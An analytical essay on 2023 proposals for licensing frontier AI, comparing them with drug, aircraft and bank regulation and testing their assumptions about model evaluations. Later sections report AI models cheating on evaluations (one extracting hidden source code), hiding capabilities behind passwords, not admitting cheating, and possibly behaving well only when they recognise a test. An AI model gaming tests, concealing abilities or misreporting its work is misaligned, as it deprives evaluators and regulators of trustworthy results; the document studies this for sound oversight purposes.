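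*Frontier AI Regulation* devotes little more than a sentence to the comparison with medicines, which became the best known. It gives more detail in its examples for the development stage. In the United States, anyone testing an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate and must fly under special restrictions. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

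The experimental aircraft is the better match for a half-trained model, because inspectors do not yet know how either will behave, whereas the pathogen programme lists agents already known to be dangerous. The pathogen programme is more useful for thinking about theft, because a thief could grow more of a stolen pathogen or copy stolen weights, and either can do harm far from the laboratory.

The example from finance is about punishment. European supervisors can revoke a bank's licence, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission can revoke a company's registration, which effectively ends public trading in its shares. A similar power would seriously threaten an AI company that runs its model on its own computers, but it would have no effect on a model whose weights were already public.

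By the end of 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had become one of the most popular comparisons. Gary Marcus had recommended an FDA-like review to the Senate in May, and 43 submissions to a US government consultation on AI accountability mentioned the agency as an inspiration, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023). Few people who invoked the FDA explained how its system would work for AI. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, complain that the debate had relied largely on "vague metaphors". (Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, had earlier written a book about the FDA.)

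### How the FDA approves a medicine

The FDA gained its power over new drugs after a mass poisoning. In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid version of a common treatment for strep throat after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. In response, Congress required companies from 1938 to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to object. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials for safety and effectiveness, as *Certified Safe* recounts.

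Drug approval now has roughly five stages. A company first looks for a promising compound and works out with the FDA which rules will apply. It then tests the compound on animals to learn about toxicity and dosage. Before giving the drug to people, it must send the FDA a trial plan, which the agency has up to 30 days to review. An ethics board also reviews the plan.

The company and the FDA also agree in advance on the trial's *endpoints*, the outcomes that will show whether the product is safe and effective. For a heart stent, an endpoint might be the percentage fall in major cardiac events.

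Human trials of a drug usually have three phases. In the first, researchers test it on fewer than 100 people over several months to look for a safe dose. In the second, they give it to up to several hundred patients for as long as two years to see whether it works and what side effects it has. The third can last one to four years, and researchers monitor up to 3,000 volunteers for both benefits and harmful reactions.

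The company submits the results in an enormous dossier, and FDA specialists have six to ten months to decide. They can inspect the company's records and premises and consult a committee of outside experts. They then either approve the drug or refuse it and ask for more evidence. After approval, the FDA collects reports of harm and can demand further studies, change the label or take the drug off the market.

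Carpenter and Ezell think the essential feature of drug approval is that the regulator both requires tests and can veto the product. Because a company needs the regulator's approval, it runs more tests than it otherwise would, and runs them the way the regulator wants. Most of the cost comes from these tests rather than from the agency's decision. Drug companies also make more money from new products than from old ones, so even a rich company has a reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug.

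The FDA has less leverage over a company after approving its drug. Companies made 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies of drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of them. This is a bad sign for proposals to release an AI model first and rely on its developer to keep testing it, as Anderljung and colleagues suggest for models whose risks are uncertain.

### From medical devices to foundation models

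The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, interviewed 20 experts and reviewed the literature to find out which parts of the FDA's system might suit foundation models. It concentrated on how the agency regulates high-risk medical devices, which include some AI software.

Its main example is an imaginary program that recognises veins in images and guides a robotic arm to take blood. The developer proposes a trial in 15 clinics with 50 patients each, and aims to show 98 per cent accuracy and shorter waiting times. The FDA approves the design before the trial starts and examines the results before the program goes on sale. After that, the agency reviews one per cent of the patient data every six months. If somebody reports a safety incident, it inspects the company's premises and internal emails.

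The institute argues that such a gate works best once a risk can be identified but before it can spread. For a foundation model, this mainly means just before release, because many other companies may build products on the model after that, and a single fault could affect all of them.

A developer would have to notify the regulator before a large training run, document its data, evaluate the model's capabilities and assess its risks. To get approval for release, it would need a third-party audit and possibly a supervised trial in realistic conditions. The developer would have the burden of proving that the model was safe enough, rather than the regulator having to prove it dangerous.

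Critical uses would need a second approval. If a company wanted to use an approved model to help diagnose patients, for example, the health regulator would review that use. The company would also have to tell users which model its product relied on. After release, developers and their business customers would report accidents and near misses, and an ombudsman could take complaints from the public. If a model proved harmful, its developer, the companies using it and the websites hosting it would have to restrict or withdraw it.

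The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal covers many more harms than *Frontier AI Regulation* does. Besides weapons and cybercrime, it covers false medical advice, poor working conditions in the supply chain, and the concentration of market power in a few companies. All of these are reasonable concerns for a regulator, but testing a model before release is a poor way to deal with some of them. For example, an examiner can't predict from a model's answers whether its developer will dominate the market. The Institute recognises that the FDA's methods suit narrow uses and may miss systemic risks and unexpected capabilities, so it suggests new exploratory tests and more monitoring after release.

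The institute also wants an AI regulator to have a budget like those of other safety agencies. The FDA had about $8 billion in 2023, and roughly half came from compulsory fees on the companies it oversees. The institute sees such fees as a way to protect a regulator's independence. A company that owes a fee by law cannot withhold it after an unwelcome decision.

The FDA can also demand far more information than most AI evaluators get, including trial data, patient records and sometimes internal emails. After approval, it publishes only a summary of the evidence, so the public still has to place considerable trust in it. The institute says the FDA's methods keep products safe "in most cases", and a footnote there cites an article on how the agency's failures contributed to the opioid crisis.

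### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

*Certified Safe*, published in August 2024, uses some of the FDA's methods but takes most of its structure from aviation. When a company such as Boeing or Airbus designs a new airliner, it needs a type certificate from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The company and the agency first draw up a *certification basis*, a list of all the requirements the design has to meet.

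Most of the list comes from federal rules, which can be very exact. A twin-engined airliner, for example, must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent from the moment it reaches 400 feet after take-off. Its emergency lights must last at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs get extra requirements, called special conditions. The Airbus A380 had 32, including one for the stairways between its two decks.

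The company then writes a plan that matches each requirement to a test or other evidence. It builds prototypes and tests them on the ground and in the air. The FAA checks the data, and its pilots repeat some of the flight tests. If the company has met every requirement, it can produce and sell aircraft of that design.

*Certified Safe* turns this into a schedule for any AI model whose developer plans to use more than 10^26 FLOP in training, run by an imaginary Federal AI Administration:

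| Phase | What the developer does | What the regulator does | What lets the project continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Reports how much computation it intends to use | Advises informally and exempts smaller models | The computation report |
| Before training | Describes the model, timetable, predicted abilities, safety measures and security | Checks the predictions and inspects the security | Authorisation to train |
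| Training | Tests saved copies of the unfinished model | Monitors the run, can pause it, and agrees the release requirements | An agreed list of requirements, a test plan and a finished model |
| Showing compliance | Runs the tests and argues that the model meets each requirement | Examines the evidence and repeats a sample of the tests | A certificate that states how the developer may release the model |
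| After release | Keeps testing the model and reports incidents | Inspects the developer, and can fine it or suspend the certificate | Continued compliance |

The developer's predictions are the most original part of this schedule. Before training, it has to estimate a range for how well the unfinished model will do at various points. Suppose it predicts that a copy saved a third of the way through will score between 50 and 60 per cent on a test of hacking skills, and the copy scores 75 per cent. The developer must then revise its later estimates, and if the new ones are much higher, it has to strengthen its security and safety measures. If the unfinished model equals the best existing ones and is still expected to improve a lot, the regulator can stop the run.

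This gives the developer a reason to predict honestly, because guessing too high means paying for protection it does not need and guessing too low risks a pause. It also partly fills a gap in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which had no rule for deciding when a result should stop training. But the rule responds more to unexpected results than to dangerous ones. A model that became dangerous exactly as predicted would not trigger it, although the regulator should by then have demanded suitable safeguards.

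While training continues, the two sides write the list of requirements for release. Each requirement should be specific and have a reliable test, and together they should cover every important risk. For example, a public chatbot might need to keep its rate of biased answers below a certain level on a standard test. If tests during training showed that the model could use the internet by itself, the regulator could add a condition that it obey websites' instructions to automated visitors. The report does not give the full list, which it says would probably be longer than the report itself.

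The case for copying the FAA rests partly on aviation's safety record. According to *Certified Safe*, American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and mid-2024, with more than ten million flights a year. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit. The figure also excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes because they happened abroad, although the FAA had certified the aircraft. Boeing had persuaded the agency to exempt the design from one requirement and concealed safety problems during certification. In 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion after the US government charged it with fraud. Exact rules and experienced inspectors make deception harder but do not prevent it.

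### What a medicine has that a model lacks

A program that takes blood is easy to evaluate because it does only one task. Examiners can count how often it finds the vein, and they know it will be used on people who need a blood test. A general-purpose model can be used for many tasks, so its developer could test it as a maths tutor and learn very little about whether it would help someone attack a power station.

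Carpenter and Ezell list several conditions that make approval work for medicines and compare them with those in AI. One is that the regulator can tell what it is approving. A drug is a particular molecule, so data from the thousands of patients who take it can be pooled. An AI model changes when someone fine-tunes it and can gain abilities when someone connects it to new software. The regulator then has to decide whether the result is a new product and whether earlier accident reports still apply to it.

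A drug trial also allows a fairly simple calculation of risk. If a drug seriously harms a proportion *p* of the people who take it, the chance that a trial of 3,000 people finds no such harm is (1 − *p*)^3000, which is below 5 per cent if *p* is greater than about 0.001. A trial without serious harm is therefore good evidence that the drug seriously harms fewer than one person in 1,000, provided the volunteers resemble the eventual patients.

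Testers could put 3,000 questions to a chatbot and do the same calculation, but the result would apply only to users who ask similar questions. Patients do not normally search for the combination of circumstances in which a medicine will kill them, whereas a person who wants to make a weapon may spend weeks looking for a wording that gets the chatbot to help, and can share it with others.

Drug regulators also know what to look for. Many medicines can damage the liver, so researchers have spent decades learning how to measure the damage and estimate its likelihood. With AI, experts may be able to list some possible disasters but not say how probable they are, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI red-teaming to the stress tests that financial regulators use to see whether a bank would survive a crisis. Regulators ran such tests before the 2008 financial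 crisis but did not imagine a severe enough fall in house prices.

Drugs and AI models also differ in who bears the risk. The FDA may approve a drug with severe side effects if its benefits are large enough, and it considers how much risk patients are willing to accept. That is reasonable when the same person gets the benefit and the side effects. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, most of the victims would never have used the model, and its benefits to users, such as writing good software, would do little to make up for the harm to them.

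Refusing approval also provides less protection with AI models than with drugs. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, and there is little danger that anyone will steal it for another use, but thieves can still copy the file of a model that fails its tests. This supports the view of Anderljung and colleagues that a government might need to control development as well as release.

The FDA's approval process is also just the most visible part of a much larger system of checks on medicines. Doctors decide who takes a medicine, insurers generally pay only for treatments on their lists, and injured patients can sue. AI has few equivalents so far, so an agency that copied only the approval process would have few other checks to rely on.

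Carpenter and Ezell leave open whether approval can work for AI, which they regard as an empirical question whose answer may change as tests improve and the industry develops. They suggest that approval may work best in an industry with only a few large companies, which are easier to watch. That is awkward for people who support both licensing and competition, and critics had warned that a licence would produce that kind of industry.

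### Approving the application instead

Many of these difficulties become smaller if the regulator approves a particular use of AI. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (August 2024), by Anna Lenhart and Sarah Myers West for the American AI Now Institute, found that FDA-style approval fits applications better than the underlying base models. Like the blood-taking program, a program that reads X-rays has patients, a purpose and an error rate.

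According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the FDA allows a medical device to contain unapproved open-source software of unknown origin if the maker isolates it from the critical parts or shows by testing that it is safe. A regulator could presumably treat a base model inside a device similarly.

The two central papers focused on the model itself mainly because someone who asks an ordinary chatbot for help with a pathogen will not apply for approval.

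Application makers may also be the wrong people to do all the testing. Carpenter and Ezell point out that application makers often have less money and expertise than the model's developer, and know less about how the model works. The two gates in *Safe before sale* deal with this fairly well, because the developer has to provide evidence about the model and the application maker only about its own use of it. But two gates would cost more than one, and the first would still have all the problems of testing a general-purpose product.

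### What the defenders say

A regulator that only looks for a few dangerous capabilities does not need a full list of a model's uses, so defenders of model approval can treat the lack of one as much less important. They still have no answer to a determined attacker or to a danger that nobody has thought to test for.

*Certified Safe* suggests that the requirements could start as broad principles and become exact rules as the regulator learned more. The regulator could keep some of its tests private, and could repeat a sample of the developer's tests without saying in advance which ones. Few data centres can train a frontier model, so the report considers secret training a "shallow" problem, meaning one that existing ideas can largely solve. This is a good answer to the worry that officials would not know who was building what, as long as training remains so expensive.

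The report calls five other problems "deep", meaning that each needs a lot more work before approval can succeed:

- writing a list of requirements that covers all the important risks
- proving that a model meets each of them
- stopping a developer from secretly using an uncertified model, or from swapping one for the model it had certified
- keeping the compute threshold useful as training becomes more efficient
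- avoiding delays that would cost the United States its lead in AI

Certification consists mostly of the first two. The report still calls approval "particularly promising", which seems too optimistic when an agency would not yet know what to require or how to check it. On the third, researchers have shown that a model can perform like a weaker one until someone enters a password. A developer could therefore hide a model's capabilities from inspectors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' true emissions from testers.

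Supporters can also point out that drug regulation was not ready in 1938 either. The FDA had 60 days to object to a new drug, and companies did not have to run the trials it now relies on. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA's standards and advances in pharmacology and experimental methods developed together and influenced each other. An AI regulator might similarly give companies a reason to invent better tests, because they could not sell their products without them.

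This is probably the best argument for starting early, but drug regulators could rely on a test that already existed. An American Medical Association laboratory found the poison in Massengill's medicine as soon as it tested for toxicity, so the law only had to make companies run that test. An AI regulator in 2023 would have had to demand some tests that nobody had yet developed.

### Banks may be a closer comparison

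Carpenter and Ezell use banking as an example mainly to show how little governments know about AI developers. US regulators collect hundreds or thousands of figures on each bank every quarter, including what large banking groups spend on outside lawyers and consultants. Government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. AI developers faced no similar reporting or examination, and often did not record the information an examiner would need.

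Banking resembles frontier AI in some ways that medicine does not. A bank changes its business constantly, so supervisors watch the company continuously instead of approving one fixed product. The largest banks are few and well known, and the failure of one can hurt people who never dealt with it. A supervisor with staff inside an AI company would not have to decide whether each update counted as a new model, because it would see the updates as they happened.

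*Frontier AI Regulation* took only one small feature from banking, the licence that supervisors can revoke. Copying bank supervision might have been more useful, but it would be expensive and would need examiners who understand AI as well as bank examiners understand loans. Bank supervision also depends on governments being able to limit the damage when a bank collapses, by guaranteeing deposits and lending to other banks. Governments have no comparable way to undo the release of a dangerous model's weights.

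## What did the papers assume could be measured?

Since nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, the 2023 schemes depended on finding out what a model could do before release. Shevlane et al. and Anderljung et al. openly acknowledged that the available tests were poor, and many of the doubts below come from their lists of limitations.

The papers mix claims about the present with hopes for later research, which makes them easy to misread. For example, Anderljung and colleagues assert that models trained with more computation tend to have broader and deeper abilities. They hope that researchers will find formulas that predict dangerous capabilities from a model's data, algorithm and computation. But their development licence depends on identifying, before training, which planned models might be dangerous, and their claim about computation is not enough to do that.

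The schemes need six things to be true:

- Testers can bring out what a model can do.
- A test score indicates real-world harm.
- Someone can draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable capability.
- A model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use.
- Training computation, or tests on smaller models, gives warning in advance.
- Usable tests will exist by the time the rules need them.

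### Bringing out what a model can do

Anderljung and colleagues' lowest risk level takes later enhancements into account, so testers have to allow for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

Shevlane and colleagues want testers to uncover "latent capabilities", but they note among the limitations that GPT-3 had existed for many months before anyone showed how much it gained from reasoning step by step. They use the term *capability overhang* for cases where a model can do something the research community does not know about.

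GPT-3 surprised people in other ways too. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes AI Dungeon, a video game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found inputs that let them use the model to discuss anything they liked. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do.

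A main reason they give for regulating frontier models is that dangerous abilities can go unnoticed. This is a problem for their proposal because one of its main remedies depends on testers finding those abilities. Better testing would help, but they also say it is nearly impossible to test for every task a foundation model might be good at.

### What 100 failures prove

Suppose testers ask a model to break into a particular kind of computer system, and it fails in all 100 independent attempts. By the same calculation as for a drug trial with 3,000 volunteers, the testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the true success rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3 per cent.

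An upper bound of 3 per cent is fairly reassuring about one person who tries once. But users could make a million attempts with a popular model, and a 3 per cent success rate would give them about 30,000 successes. The true number may well be zero, since a model that can never do the task would also fail 100 times, so the test result doesn't show which is the case. To get the upper bound down to one in a million, testers would need about three million failures in a row. That might be feasible if a computer checked the results, but not if a biologist had to judge each answer.

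A rare success is also more useful in fields where successes are easy to identify. Someone who attempts a million break-ins will know which ones worked, but someone with a million recipes for a pathogen, most of them wrong, has no easy way to find the right ones.

The 3 per cent bound also applies only to the prompts and tools that the testers tried. A model that failed 100 times without internet access might still succeed more than 3 per cent of the time with a search engine.

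### From a score to a harm

Anderljung and colleagues want evaluations to be "strongly indicative" of dangerous capabilities. They list this as an improvement for the field to work on, so they did not think the tests of 2023 had achieved it.

Even a perfect test of a model's capabilities would not measure the harm it would cause. Shevlane and colleagues note that determined, well-resourced terrorist groups often fail to cause extreme harm, so a model that is good at one part of an attack may add little to the danger. But a score can also make a model look too safe. They warn that a model might later use other models as tools, including ones that did not exist when it was tested, and that society might be less resilient than expected.

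Testers also cannot carry out the harm they are worried about, so they need a safe substitute. A high score in Google DeepMind's game "Make-me-say", for example, would show that a model can steer a conversation, but Shevlane and colleagues offer no evidence that a model with this skill could also persuade an engineer to hand over a password.

A score also loses its meaning if the model has already seen the test. OpenAI left BIG-bench, a public collection of more than 200 tests, out of the results in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) because parts of the collection had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data. If the same thing happened with a safety test, the model might learn to pass it without becoming any safer. Shevlane and colleagues suggest keeping some tests private, which makes such accidents less likely but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the tests are good.

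### Where to draw the line

Anderljung and colleagues say it is unclear where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". One of their examples is a model that lets a non-expert design and make a new biological or chemical weapon. To turn this into a test, someone would have to decide how much the non-expert may already know, how long they get and how often they must succeed.

They suggest that an expert regulator could keep and revise a list of dangerous capabilities. They worry that the regulator would gradually expand the list and overburden developers, so a legislature might specify what the regulator has to consider, such as the scale and probability of harm. But they expect estimates of these to be "exceedingly difficult and contentious".

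Shevlane and colleagues want tests that cover a wide range of difficulty and, where practical, give a numerical score, so that researchers can see when a model is approaching a possible danger threshold. Such tests would help a regulator that already had a threshold, but they would not establish what the threshold should be. Shevlane and colleagues also leave open which combinations of capabilities would be most dangerous.

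Better measurement could not completely settle whether to release a model. Anderljung and colleagues say that the decision should also take account of the model's benefits, and two regulators who agreed on every test result could still disagree about whether those benefits were worth the risk.

### Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

Shevlane and colleagues require assurance before a highly dangerous model is released, and that assurance depends on tests predicting how the model will behave in use. They hope for a process that could show with high confidence that even a very capable model is not dangerously misaligned.

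They also explain that this is hard because a model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent a shutdown. They suggest testing models in many more settings, with other AI systems helping to write the tests, and using "honeypots", staged situations in which a model has a chance to misbehave. Researchers would also need to understand why behaviour in one setting does or does not carry over to another.

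A model that can recognise a test creates a harder problem, which the paper calls *deceptive alignment*. One model may always behave well, while another behaves well only when it recognises a test. Both give the same results in every test that the second model recognises, so running more of these tests will not tell them apart. This is one reason Shevlane and colleagues want researchers to study a model's internal workings too, but in 2023 researchers could not yet verify a model's goals this way.

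The same problem could affect capability tests, because a model that hid its hacking skills would appear to lack them. Test results could also mislead without any deception. Anderljung and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers already knew that models can behave differently in testing and in use.

Using the tests could make them less reliable. If developers keep abandoning models that fail, they may favour training methods that produce models good at passing. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their proposal.

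### Warning before the training run

Anderljung and colleagues say there is "no rigorous method" for determining in advance whether a planned model will have broad and sufficiently dangerous capabilities. They use a compute threshold instead, inferring that more computation makes both useful and dangerous abilities more likely. This inference is reasonable, but they could not check it because no broadly capable model yet seemed sufficiently dangerous.

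Shevlane and colleagues rely more on testing smaller models and forecasting what a larger one will do. Some evidence suggested this could work. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final *loss*, a measure of its error at predicting the next token, from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. It had also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most one thousandth of the computation.

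OpenAI's HumanEval forecast left out the 15 hardest problems. Very low success rates are difficult or impossible to estimate, according to OpenAI, so it used only problems that every smaller model could solve at least once, given enough attempts. The method therefore works for skills that small models already have to some degree, but a developer worried about bioweapons most needs a warning about skills that small models have never shown.

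### The dispute over sudden abilities

Whether small models can give that warning depends partly on whether abilities really appear suddenly. Ganguli and colleagues, whom Shevlane and colleagues cite on this point, give the example of adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 per cent. Overall loss had improved smoothly, but Ganguli and colleagues say specific abilities are harder to predict, just as the weather on a particular day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

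*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that larger models have and smaller ones do not. It calls these abilities *emergent*, and nobody could have predicted them just by extending the smaller models' results. One example is a test of word meaning on which GPT-3 did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers had suggested that the model's basic design might be the reason. Google then trained PaLM, a model of broadly the same design, with about eight times as much computation, and it beat chance, so GPT-3's failure was not due to a limit of the design.

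Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (April 2023) that the sudden jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose three models of increasing size get each digit of an answer right with probability 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. If a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, their expected scores are these probabilities raised to the fifth power, or about 3, 33 and 77 per cent. This treats the digits as independent, which the paper admits is not quite true. On a test of 20 questions, the smallest model would probably get none right and appear to have no ability.

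"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability came from the choice of scoring method, using models from the GPT-3 family. When nearly correct answers earned partial credit, performance in arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. Under strict scoring with more questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-bench, emergent abilities appeared under at most 5 of the 39 preferred scoring methods. The paper also showed that a suitable scoring rule could make image models appear to gain abilities suddenly. It concluded that the emergent abilities reported so far in language models were probably a result of how researchers analysed the data, but it did not rule out that such models could have them.

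Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that strict scoring often measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is not much use. He agreed that a smoother measure would be very valuable if it could predict the strict score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. He also noted that even a smoother measure changed sharply on one task, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

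Anderljung and colleagues mostly side with Wei. They say the important thing about a driverless car is how often it crashes. They also say a forecaster has to choose a smooth measure before knowing which one will work. For example, a wrong answer to a sum might score well on one measure because it is numerically close, and on another because it contains only one mistake, and the two measures could lead to different forecasts. The computer scientist Tianshi Li made a similar objection in *Quanta Magazine* (2024), saying that the "mirage" paper does not explain how to predict which measures will jump, or when.

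For a regulator, the two sides are closer than the word "mirage" suggests. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a developer can get earlier warning by asking more questions and giving partial credit. That would help the 2023 proposals, but someone has to work out what partial credit means for a laboratory procedure in which one wrong step can ruin the result, and neither side had a general way to do this. Forecasting was still difficult in 2024, when *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* appeared. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, found that smoother measures remove some jumps but not others. On one benchmark, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) got useful forecasts only from models within about a hundredfold of the target's computation.

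### Whether the tests would be ready

Shevlane and colleagues suggest that policymakers could make external audits compulsory, but describe the supply of auditors and outside evaluations as under-developed. Anderljung and colleagues say that testing for dangerous capabilities in 2023 largely meant defining a bad behaviour and having people try to provoke it with "qualitative and bespoke techniques". Both groups favour investing in better tests, but neither gives a date by which they would exist. Anderljung and colleagues also advise regulators to assume that the next generation of models could be dangerous, which leaves little time to develop the tests.

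The papers call for new tests that are, among other things, standardised, objective, cheap and automatic. They also state that outside testers need creativity and judgment, and that drawing out a new model's abilities is often an "art". These aims conflict to some extent. A standard test treats every developer equally, but it is easier to train for and less likely to reveal something unexpected. A regulator would probably need both standard and creative tests, though creative tests are harder to defend when a company challenges a refusal.

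Secrecy could slow the work further. Shevlane and colleagues warn that questions for testing dangerous skills could also help someone train a model in those skills, and that the best elicitation methods would be useful to criminals. Researchers therefore can't share their tests as freely as most scientific methods, which makes it harder to find each other's mistakes and agree on a standard.

### If an assumption failed

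Some parts of the schemes could survive without good measurements:

| What turns out to be impossible | What stops working | What could still help |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out a model's full abilities | Release decisions based on a clean test | Monitoring and withdrawal, if the developer has kept the weights |
| Inferring harm from a score | Sorting models by risk | Reports of real incidents, if the early ones are small |
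| Agreeing on a line | Consistent decisions about similar models | A cautious line that a legislature simply chooses |
| Predicting use from tests | Assurance that a capable model will behave | Limits based on capability alone |
| Getting warning before training | The forecast on which a training decision rests | Tests during training, and smaller steps between models |
| Having tests ready in time | Gates that depend on test results | Reporting duties and protection against theft |

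An imperfect threshold is probably the easiest failure to tolerate. Legislators set speed limits without knowing exactly which speed is dangerous, and they can change the limits later. A lack of early warning is also manageable if models improve gradually. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that standards could forbid large jumps, perhaps by limiting a new model to some multiple of the computation used for the largest model "known to be safe". But someone would still have to establish that the earlier model was safe.

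It would be much worse if behaviour in tests did not predict behaviour in use. Shevlane and colleagues' rule for identifying highly dangerous models would still partly work, because they already assume that a model may be misaligned. But nobody could provide the assurance they require before release. A regulator would have to either refuse every highly dangerous model or accept assurances that meant little. If models could also hide their capabilities, the regulator would not know which ones were highly dangerous.

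If good tests did not arrive in time, the outcome would depend on who had the burden of proof. A licence would become a ban if developers had to prove safety, and would let nearly every model through if the regulator had to prove danger. Anderljung and colleagues' risk levels favour release, because notable uncertainty alone does not block it. A poor test could therefore help a dangerous model reach the public, since testers who missed the danger would put the model in the uncertain category rather than the one that forbids release. Shevlane and colleagues list this kind of misplaced trust in evaluations among the limitations, and call evaluation "necessary but not sufficient".

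## Have those assumptions held up since 2023?

AI developers and government institutes now run many of the tests the 2023 papers asked for, so there is evidence on all six assumptions. Testers have become fairly good at showing that a model has a dangerous ability, but it has become harder to show that a model lacks one, partly because recent models cheat in tests and can often distinguish tests from ordinary use.

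### Eleven hours or 270?

In June 2026 METR (2026) published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that shows how difficult elicitation has become. METR is a non-profit that grew out of the team that tested GPT-4 for the Alignment Research Center. It gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR then estimates the model's *50 per cent time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

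For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had estimated a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. For Sol it got three very different answers, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated:

| How METR scores cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
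| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

None of the scoring rules is obviously right. If METR scores cheating as failure, it may underrate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Scoring cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so the interval stretches to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

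The main concern in the 2023 papers was that testers would miss models' abilities. METR found plenty of ability, but some of it was the ability to game the test. A regulator worried about hacking might reasonably count that as a dangerous capability too.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores. The judgment was probably sensible, but OpenAI, whose model METR was checking, had supplied those scores. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

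Other models besides Sol have cheated. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its hacking tests, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked had tried to cheat at least some of the time. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of its runs. These are minimum figures, because AISI used another AI model to find the cheating and that model may have missed some.

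Asking the models about their cheating did not help much. They did not reliably admit to it, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI's staff therefore read the transcripts behind the capability results they publish, and they know of no published score that cheating has inflated. Elicitation can still work, but someone has to check how the model got its score.

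### From a benchmark to a laboratory

The best evidence on whether a high test score means real-world harm comes from a randomized trial in a biology laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

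The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the work, and the assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four people with access to language models completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without access (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could not measure the difference precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of access ranges from a reduction of about three-quarters in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase.

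Hong and colleagues designed their trial expecting success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore does not prove that the models were no help.

There were signs of a modest benefit. In the group with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, more people reached the step in the group with models than in the other group. After seeing how few people had finished, they added an analysis that combined the tasks. It suggested that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

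The small effect was a surprise because the models had outperformed experts on written biology tests. One explanation is that experts write the test questions, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave wrong answers in the task that involved analysing genetic sequences. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

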